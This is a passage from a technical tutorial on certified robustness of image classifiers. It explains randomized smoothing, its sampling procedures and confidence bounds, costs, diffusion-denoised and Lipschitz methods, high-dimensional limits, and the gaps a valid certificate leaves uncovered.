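Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reach the same radius with an argument closer to the Lipschitz margins described earlier. Averaging over noise makes each class's share of the votes change smoothly as x moves, however jagged f is. They first prove a fixed limit on how fast that share can change. This limit alone is loose, certifying a radius of only about 0.63σ even when the vote is unanimous.

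The waste arises because a share of votes can change quickly when the vote is fairly even, but only slowly near 0% or 100%. Salman and colleagues allow for this by converting each share p into a score Φ⁻¹(p), which stretches the scale near both ends. Among all classifiers with the same share p, a half-space again gives the fastest change. The half-space's score changes at a rate of exactly 1/σ at every p, so the score of any class has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

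An attack of length ‖δ‖ lowers the leading class's score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises a rival's score by at most the same amount. To change the answer, the attack has to close the gap Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), so 2‖δ‖/σ must be at least as large as that gap. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so calculating it doesn't require multiplying together the constants of the network's layers.

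### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, a base classifier can be built from half-spaces that has exactly the same shares at x but whose smoothed version changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires another fact about f, such as how it votes under a second kind of noise.

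The theorem gives the exact radius for a two-class linear classifier, because such a classifier is the worst case the theorem allows for. The linear classifier in the first section returned A when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 was positive, and its exact ℓ2 radius at (3, 4) was 4. If we smooth it with σ = 2, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so A gets Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the votes, and the theorem gives R = 2 × 2 = 4. Smoothing doesn't change the answers of such a classifier.

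Other classifiers can be far more robust than their certificates indicate. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number. With σ = 1, f returns B when x lies between −0.613 and 0.613, and A otherwise. At x = 0, about 46% of the noisy copies land in the B interval, so A is the majority class with 54% and the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x in either direction makes the noisy copies land in that interval less often, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius at 0 is infinite.

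Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. To find out where, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example within 1.5R and 2R. They found one for 17% of the images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R. So for about half of the images, the certified radius is at least half of the true one. For the other half, the test doesn't show how close the two radii are, since g may be robust beyond 2R or the attack may have been too weak.

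### PREDICT and CERTIFY

The theorem uses exact probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling, with one procedure for answering and another for certifying. The first, PREDICT, takes an input x, a number of samples n and a permitted error rate α.

1. Make n noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the votes.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes.
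3. Considering only the votes for those two classes, calculate how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least this uneven.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With 100 samples and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns an answer only if the split is at least 67 to 33. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

PREDICT abstains less often on close votes when it draws more samples. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The appendix of Cohen and colleagues' paper shows that g is often wrong on images with close votes. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of images answered correctly by 4 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly by 7.

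CERTIFY has a harder task, because it has to estimate how large the lead is.

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as a guess at the leading class.
2. Make a large batch of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA from the count, using a standard method called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The bound is the lowest share of votes at which a count this high would still have a probability of α.
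4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY uses the first batch only to choose the class. If it also used those votes to measure the class's lead, it would tend to overestimate that lead, because a class can come first partly by luck.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the guessed class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, with α = 0.001. The observed share is 0.990 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Using the observed share directly would give 1.16, so with this many samples the lower bound reduces the radius only slightly. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound would fall to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

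CERTIFY simplifies the theorem by counting all votes not won by the leading class as votes for a single rival, so pB becomes 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up. When those votes are spread across several classes, the simplification loses certificates that the theorem would allow. If one class has 40% of the votes and no other has more than 10%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.51σ, but CERTIFY abstains because no class has a majority. It also abstains when the true majority is too narrow for the sample to confirm, or when the first batch suggests the wrong class.

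### Why unanimous votes still give a limited radius

The radius is finite even if all n votes agree, because a class with a true share slightly below 100% could also have won every vote in the sample. The lower bound on the share is then α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return with these settings is therefore about 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius (α = 0.001) |
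|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as much computation raises the last limit by only about half of σ. A graph of certified accuracy for one value of σ therefore drops suddenly to zero at that limit, even if many inputs are robust well beyond it.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is more conservative than α requires. When the true share is above α^(1/n), no sample can produce a bound that is too high, so the chance of error is zero rather than the permitted 0.1%. Voráček's version adds a random number to the calculation, which makes the chance of error exactly α for every true share. Its bound is never lower than the standard one at the same α, but the gain is usually small. For 100,000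 unanimous votes, the median radius rises from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

### What α promises

With α set to 0.001, at most one run of CERTIFY in a thousand will produce a lower bound above pA, the true share of the class it selected. This limit applies to the procedure before the noise is drawn. Once a run has finished, its certificate is either true or false, and, as Voráček points out, the interval offers no guarantee about any single estimate.

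The value of α also does not limit the share of certificates that are false. The earlier figure of at most ten false certificates per 10,000, on average, is per input tested, not per certificate issued. If none of the inputs is robust at a given radius, every certificate issued at that radius is false. A developer might have to test 15,000 inputs to obtain 10,000 certificates, and would then expect up to 15 of them to be false.

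In practice the number is probably lower. An unlucky sample makes the lower bound too high, but the certificate is false only if some change within the stated radius alters the answer. The attack test suggests that g may be robust beyond the radius that its true vote share justifies.

A developer who needs all 10,000 certificates to be true can set a much smaller α. If α is one in ten million for each input, the chance of even one false certificate among 10,000 tested inputs is at most 0.1%. This change reduces the radius in the worked example only from 1.145 to 1.13, and the limit for unanimous votes from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Running CERTIFY repeatedly on one input and keeping the largest radius raises the chance of a false certificate. After 100 runs at α = 0.001, the chance that at least one bound was too high could be almost 10%.

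False certificates also hardly affect certified accuracy over a large test set. Cohen and colleagues derive a formula that corrects for them. If CERTIFY returns the correct class with a large enough radius for 60% of 10,000 test inputs, then with 99.9% confidence the true certified accuracy on those inputs is at least 59.8%.

### The guarantee belongs to g

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. Smoothing does not make the base network f any harder to fool, so a tiny change to x may still flip its prediction. A developer who certifies g but then runs f once on each input to save time has no guarantee.

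Nobody can run g exactly, because its definition involves infinitely many noisy copies. Users instead run PREDICT, which uses a finite random sample and so can disagree with g. Suppose CERTIFY returns class A with a radius of 1.15, and an attacker then changes the input by less than that. The certificate may be false, with a probability of at most α, and PREDICT may return the wrong class at the changed input, also with a probability of at most α. The chance of getting a class other than A is therefore at most 2α, or 0.2% at the usual setting. PREDICT may also abstain, and an attacker who can bring the vote close to a tie can make it abstain often, even inside the certified radius.

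### What the samples cost

The main practical weakness of randomised smoothing is the time that sampling takes. On a single graphics card in 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that rate, the 500 ImageNet images they certified would take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take about two months. Predicting a class without certifying it, using PREDICT with 100 samples, took only 0.15 seconds per image.

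Smoothing is still slow on faster processors, partly because networks have grown too. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for ordinary smoothing of a vision transformer on much newer data-centre hardware. A deployed system would have to repeat this computation for every new image.

Three recent proposals reduce the cost in different ways, and only one of them leaves the guarantee intact.

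**Stopping early.** Developers often only want to know whether an input is robust at a radius r chosen in advance, and 100,000 samples are usually far more than they need. To certify a radius of σ, CERTIFY needs a lower bound above 84.1%, which 40 unanimous votes provide. But developers don't know beforehand which inputs will need so few samples. Checking the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stopping at the first success would not be valid, because each check is another chance to certify an input wrongly.

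Voráček replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true share with probability at least 1 − α. One version checks the votes only after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and assigns each check a part of α so that the parts add up to at most α.

A second version tests each candidate value of pA with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if that value were the true one. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000 units. If the gambler reaches 1,000 units, the candidate value is almost certainly wrong, and the procedure discards it. The procedure stops once the remaining values all lie on the same side of the share that r requires.

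In Voráček's tests on CIFAR-10, the betting version needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an input was robust at a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 to 2,200 at radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The guarantee is as strong as before, with the same α. The developer loses only the exact radius, because the procedure just tests whether the input is robust at the chosen r. Inputs very close to the threshold can still need very many samples.

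The Laplace-bridged smoothing of Lin and colleagues, published in April 2026, runs the network once on the clean input instead of running it on noisy copies. It calculates how the network's internal features respond to very small changes, and treats that response as linear to estimate how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores. It then approximates the result by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution is quick because each sample is only a short list of numbers. The procedure counts how often each class has the highest probability and calculates a radius as CERTIFY does.

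The time per image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, one network's time fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. The confidence bound accounts for the randomness of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. They prove a limit on the error of the Dirichlet step, but the limit contains an unspecified constant, applies only when the class scores spread very little, and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. The radius calculation does not account for either error.

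Their own results suggest that the errors are large. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and set σ to 0.5. Ordinary smoothing, which counts real votes, confirmed a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of the test images. The new method reported one on 85.4%. So for at least 77% of the images, it reported a majority that ordinary smoothing did not confirm. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 0% with ordinary smoothing and 75.2% with the new method.

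The radii therefore do not hold for g. Although they might describe a different classifier, which runs the network once and returns the top Dirichlet class, the smoothing theorem does not cover that classifier either. The theorem applies only to averages over noise, so the method estimates a radius without guaranteeing it.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) offers an explicitly weaker guarantee that accepts a known rate of error. Its proxy certificate runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the top score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer first runs ordinary certification on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs, then chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that failed certification.

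An attacker could alter an input to make approval more likely, but the smoothing theorem limits the increase. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of length 0.14, with σ = 0.5, the false approval rate on the calibration set must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. For attacks of length 0.75, it must stay below 0.08%. A calibration set of 500 inputs is too small to establish such a low rate, so the basic method cannot certify against attacks of that length. A version that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input can certify against them, but it takes more computation.

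On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70.1%. The approval took one run of the network and the label took a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, for a total of 51 runs instead of 2,000.

The proxy's guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs will be both approved and open to a change of answer within the radius. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, nearly one approval in eleven could therefore be false. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. CERTIFY's error rate of 0.1% applies to each input separately, wherever the input comes from. The proxy's 5% limit applies only to the average, so the error rate can be much higher for a rare class, and the limit depends on future inputs resembling the calibration set.

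Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate such errors, like auditing large datasets. It can also serve as a first filter, with full certification only for the inputs it rejects. This recovers the certificates that the proxy misses, but it raises the average to 829 runs per image, and ordinary smoothing needs only 2.4 times as many. Inputs that pass the proxy still carry the weaker guarantee because they skip full certification.

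## How large are the guarantees, and what limits them?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues published certified accuracies for ImageNet that later work still uses as a baseline. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, their best smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered photographs it labelled correctly) of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 3.0, they needed four times as much noise, and the classifier had a clean accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12%. That is still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But even a radius of 3.0 is small. An attacker who spreads such a change evenly over the photograph can move each pixel value by only about two levels out of 255.

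### Removing the noise before classifying

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so a poor denoiser causes more noisy copies to be misclassified but can't make a certificate false.

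The first denoisers trained for this purpose reached a certified accuracy of only 33% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by recovering images from noise. During training, the model sees mixtures of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where x is an image and α falls as the noise increases. Each vote then takes four steps.

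1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Find the α for which σ² = (1−α)/α, and multiply the noisy image by √α. It now looks like one of the model's training mixtures.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary pretrained network.

For example, these diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0, and α is one half.

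A diffusion model normally needs hundreds of passes to generate an image, but here a single pass took less computation and was more accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first pass has all the available information about the original image, and that each later pass adds fresh noise and can only destroy some of that information.

"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" used only pretrained models and certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Some of the gain over 2019 results comes from larger networks and extra training data. At radius 3.0, the method certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

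Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why the advantage disappears as the noise grows. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the model's error in estimating the noise, so a larger σ magnifies the error and the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To counter this, they search for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, then train the classifier on the denoised images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, this raised certified accuracy from 42.8% to 46.6%. They tested 500 images, so chance could explain part of the gain.

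### The best results since 2022

Certified accuracy from smoothing on ImageNet has improved little since then. The highest figures come from DensePure, another 2022 method, which runs the full diffusion process several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still lists it well ahead of Carlini and colleagues' method, with 67.0% against 54.3% at radius 1.0 and 42.2% against 29.5% at radius 2.0. HyCAS, a newer method from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), certifies 32.7% at radius 1.5 with a clean accuracy of 72.3%. It beat every baseline in its paper's comparison, but Carlini and colleagues had reached 38.1% at that radius four years earlier.

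Deterministic methods started lower but have improved faster. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BRONet, a network built from orthogonal layers. When its training includes two million generated images, BRONet has a clean accuracy of 52.3% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 40.7% at radius 0.14, 30.3% at 0.28 and 21.6% at 0.42. These radii are the conventional 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, rounded. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter network described earlier, does slightly better at 0.14 without the generated images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version of LipNeXt for radius 1.0, where it had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

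The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets. All radii are ℓ2.

| Method | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | – | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (57) | 12 (44) |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | – | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
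| BRONet, deterministic (Lai and colleagues) | 40.7 (52.3) | – | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, deterministic (Hu and colleagues) | 41.2 (57.0) | – | 22.4 (41.0) | – | – |

No single classifier achieves all the results in any row of the table except BRONet's, which has only one entry. The smoothing results use the best σ for each radius, but a user has to choose one σ in advance.

At radius 1.0, LipNeXt certifies fewer photographs than plain smoothing did in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues certify more at 1.0 than LipNeXt does at 0.14. However, LipNeXt's certificate has no sampling error and takes one run of the network instead of thousands. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt model has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42. A fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' classifier has a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certifies 65.5% at radius 0.5,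 so it must certify at least 65.5% at 0.42.

Smoothing has this lead largely because, unlike Lipschitz methods, it can use the best pretrained networks. Lai and colleagues also prove that a small Lipschitz constant limits how complicated a function the network can fit, and so how far it can widen the margins on a large, varied dataset. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, nobody has yet used this approach to certify a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

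Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% certified accuracy for their method on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, without fine-tuning. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 57.0% from a rerun with a tenth as many noise samples, and Hedayatnia and colleagues got 45.2% with a smaller classifier.

### Converting between norms

All of these figures are for ℓ2, while much of the work on bound propagation and certified training uses ℓ∞. The two kinds of result don't belong in one ranking, but a certificate in either norm implies some guarantee in the other. For a change δ to an input of d numbers,

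‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand inequality holds because ‖δ‖₂² is a sum of d squares, none larger than ‖δ‖∞². If a classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius R, any change of less than R/√d to each number has an ℓ2 length below R, so the certificate also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/388, or 0.0013, which is about a third of one grey level. Digital images store whole levels, so an attacker who changes every pixel by the smallest possible step is outside the guarantee.

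Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8 levels guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, because the attacker may put the whole change into one number. Neither of these certificates implies the other, so a classifier could be robust to one kind of attack and fail against the other.

The conversion can still be useful on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3 levels. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that ℓ2 radius, and those certificates also cover ℓ∞ changes of two levels, one of the two standard limits in certified training. The other limit, eight levels, requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' best classifier certified only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75.

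### Limits in high dimensions

For Gaussian smoothing, no proof that uses only the vote shares can remove the factor √d from the conversion to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d. As the previous section explained, for any change longer than R there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its answer. Changing every number by slightly more than R/√d makes the total change longer than R.

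In two 2020 papers, researchers examined whether a different kind of noise would help. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. They proved that, for a wide class of such distributions and a fixed noise level, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. Yang, Duan and colleagues showed more generally, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, that when d is large, methods that use only the vote shares can't achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

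More noise would enlarge the radius, but certifying 8 levels on a 224 by 224 image would take an impractical amount. The ℓ2 radius would need to be about 12. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that σ can increase with resolution, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise. If the smaller image is recognisable at σ = 0.25, the larger one should be recognisable at σ = 1. This helps only to the extent that neighbouring pixels are similar, and the ImageNet classifiers in the table still use a σ of at most 1.

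All of these limits assume that the proof uses only the vote shares under one noise distribution. A proof that uses more information can avoid them, as the one-number example from the previous section shows. In that example, f returned B between −0.613 and 0.613, and the vote at x = 0 with σ = 1 certified a radius of only 0.1. If the votes are measured again with σ = 2, f gives A 76%, while the worst classifier that fits the first vote would give A 52%. The second measurement rules out that classifier, so a certificate that used both could have a larger radius.

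Linyi Li and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. They proved that, when a base classifier's votes meet certain conditions, the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss in the conversion to ℓ∞. The proof applies to a real network only if the network meets those conditions.

Later proposals have chipped at the limits in other ways:

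- **Smaller pieces.** Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two lower-resolution images and smooth each separately. For ordinary smoothing they start from an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that falls as 1/√d. With pieces of m and n numbers, the limit falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead. For two equal halves this is 2.8/√d, so the method raises the ceiling almost threefold but leaves the rate of decline unchanged.
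- **Lipschitz information.** Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, add a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change, along with tighter confidence intervals. A classifier that changes gradually can't have the sudden boundary of the worst case, so its certificates improve. The price is that the developer must now know something about the inside of the network.

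A third idea is to discard some noisy copies before the vote, for instance because they look unreliable. The proof then needs care, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) shows by recertifying a released model from the AuditVotes method. That method's radius formula uses the leading class's share of the remaining votes, but its proof is about the share of all noisy copies that pass the filter and are assigned to that class.

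The difference can be large. Suppose the filter keeps 60% of the copies, and the model assigns 90% of those to class A and 10% to class B. The formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But A has 54% of all copies and B has 6%, which supports a radius of only 0.83σ if the filter is arbitrary. Proving a larger radius would require knowing something about the filter. In the recertified model, filtering also reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 76.0%.

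### More noise, less accuracy

For a given share of the votes, the certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ. But more noise hides more of the image, which lowers the share. Sun and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet with Carlini and colleagues' method, using 10,000 noise samples per image. The columns after clean accuracy give certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius.

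| Noise | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero in the first row results from the sampling limit described in the previous section, since even 10,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of at most 1.6. Doubling σ raises this limit enough that it no longer forces a zero, but it lowers clean accuracy by 18 percentage points.

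The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method, which is unrelated to the 2024 method despite the shared name. One smoothed classifier selects a σ for the image, and a second one uses that σ to classify it. The proof works only if σ stays the same throughout the certified region. Otherwise an attacker could change the answer by changing the noise level. The first classifier therefore needs a certificate too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10 this added about 60% to the computing time.

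Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over the best earlier method of this type at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the largest being a rise from 41.0% to 48.0%. In the same table, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 does better at 2.0. On ImageNet, their method offers one classifier with reasonable results at both small and large radii, but it loses a few points at each.

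Noise reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove that smoothing can shrink the region of inputs belonging to a class, and that this makes accuracy differ between classes. In a simple example, the input is a single number, and the base classifier f returns B between −1 and 1 and A elsewhere. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns B only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, the range is about −0.47 to 0.47. With σ = 1.5, the range disappears, because even at the centre most noisy copies fall where f returns A. The smoothed classifier then returns A with a certificate everywhere, including where B is correct.

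The shrinkage gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. For the smoothed classifier to predict B at the centre of B's region, the region must extend 0.67σ in each direction on a line, 1.18σ in a disc, and about σ√d in a ball of d dimensions. Real classes aren't balls, and a network trained on noisy images can learn larger regions that offset the shrinkage. But Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that such training doesn't always prevent it. An overall certified accuracy of 50% could mean that half of every class is certified or that the smoothed classifier never predicts some classes, and only figures for each class would distinguish the two.

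### The average certified radius

Certified accuracy has to be reported separately for each radius, so many papers also report the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a best average of 2.886 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with σ = 1.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They prove that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a program that answers "1" to every image ignores its input, so its votes are unanimous however much noise is added. With 10,000 samples and σ = 10, every certificate has a radius of 32, which is more than the distance between any two possible MNIST images. About 11% of the test digits are ones, so the program's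 average certified radius is about 3.6, which is higher than the real classifier's. Raising σ to 100 raises the average to 36.

Progress on easy inputs also raises the average far more than progress on hard ones. Raising the leading class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to the radius. An input at 50% would have to reach 78% to gain as much. An input whose correct class rises from 5% to 45% adds nothing, because it still has no certificate.

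Sun, Mao and colleagues found that the training methods that had raised the average certified radius consistently weakened robustness on hard inputs. To test whether a focus on easy inputs explained the higher averages, they discarded hard images from the training data and gave easy ones more weight. This was enough to match or beat the best published averages, so a higher average does not necessarily mean progress in robustness.

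Lipschitz networks can have a similar problem, because one common training method rewards a larger margin on every image, even when the margin is already large. Lai and colleagues reduce the reward once an image's margin is large enough, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for other images. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with their method and 0.275 with the older one, and the radii varied less between images.

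Sun, Mao and colleagues propose replacing the average with the distribution of pA over the test set, where pA here means the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at any radius r is then the fraction of inputs whose pA is at least Φ(r/σ). That threshold is 84% when σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The distribution doesn't depend on a sampling limit such as 3.2σ or 3.8σ, and it shows differences among inputs with pA below 50%, which all count the same in the average.

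## What does a true certificate leave uncovered?

A valid certificate with a large radius can still accompany a wrong answer. It can also fail to cover the change an attacker makes, or cover a change that should alter the answer. More samples and tighter bounds don't fix these problems, because the proof is already sound but shows only that the prediction stays the same within the radius.

### A constant answer can be wrong

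Cullen and colleagues imagine a useless classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. Its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, at every input. If that class is "stop sign", a photograph of a cat is certified as a stop sign with the same radius. The certificate is true, and it understates the classifier's robustness, since no change to the input would alter the answer.

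In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, to argue that accuracy and resistance to small changes are not enough to describe a robust model. It also matters whether the model's answer changes when the input's content does.

A certificate for an unlabelled input can show that an attacker hasn't changed the classifier's answer. Suppose an attacker changes a clean photograph x₀ by at most ε, and the developer receives the result, x. If the smoothed classifier g has a certified radius at x larger than ε, then x₀ is inside the certified region and g(x₀) = g(x). But the answer is right only if g was right about x₀, which the developer never sees. If the attacker can make changes larger than ε, x₀ may be outside the region, and the certificate doesn't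 show that the answer is unchanged.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer can't change when the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. But they point out that even then the answer may be wrong, and that the certificate doesn't reveal whether someone has attacked the input.

A labelled test set can supply some of the missing information, because the developer can use it to check what proportion of the certified answers are correct. In the first section's five-image table, two of the three answers certified at radius 0.5 were correct. Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this proportion, because it counts both certified errors and uncertified inputs as failures.

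The proportion also applies only to inputs that resemble the test set, and an attacker may choose others. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. The diffusion-based smoothed classifier from the previous section gets 82.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs right. If its errors are independent, an attacker who submits five photographs has a 61% chance of finding at least one error. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack easier.

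Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with this part of it and argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. The gradient recipe described in the first section reaches only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, yet it produces an error almost every time on an undefended network. A certificate rules out such recipes within its radius, which is a real gain even if the ordinary error rate rises.

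### Changes outside the perturbation set

The largest ℓ2 radius in the previous section's table of ImageNet results was 3.0. Many changes that leave a photograph recognisable are much larger.

| Change to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 26 |
| Putting a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a white area | 35 |
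| Brightening every pixel by 0.4 on the 0–1 scale | 155 |

The first change is hard to see, and the patch covers less than 1% of the image. A slight camera rotation moves every edge in the picture, so its ℓ2 size is usually large too. A certificate with a radius of 3.0 does not cover any of these changes.

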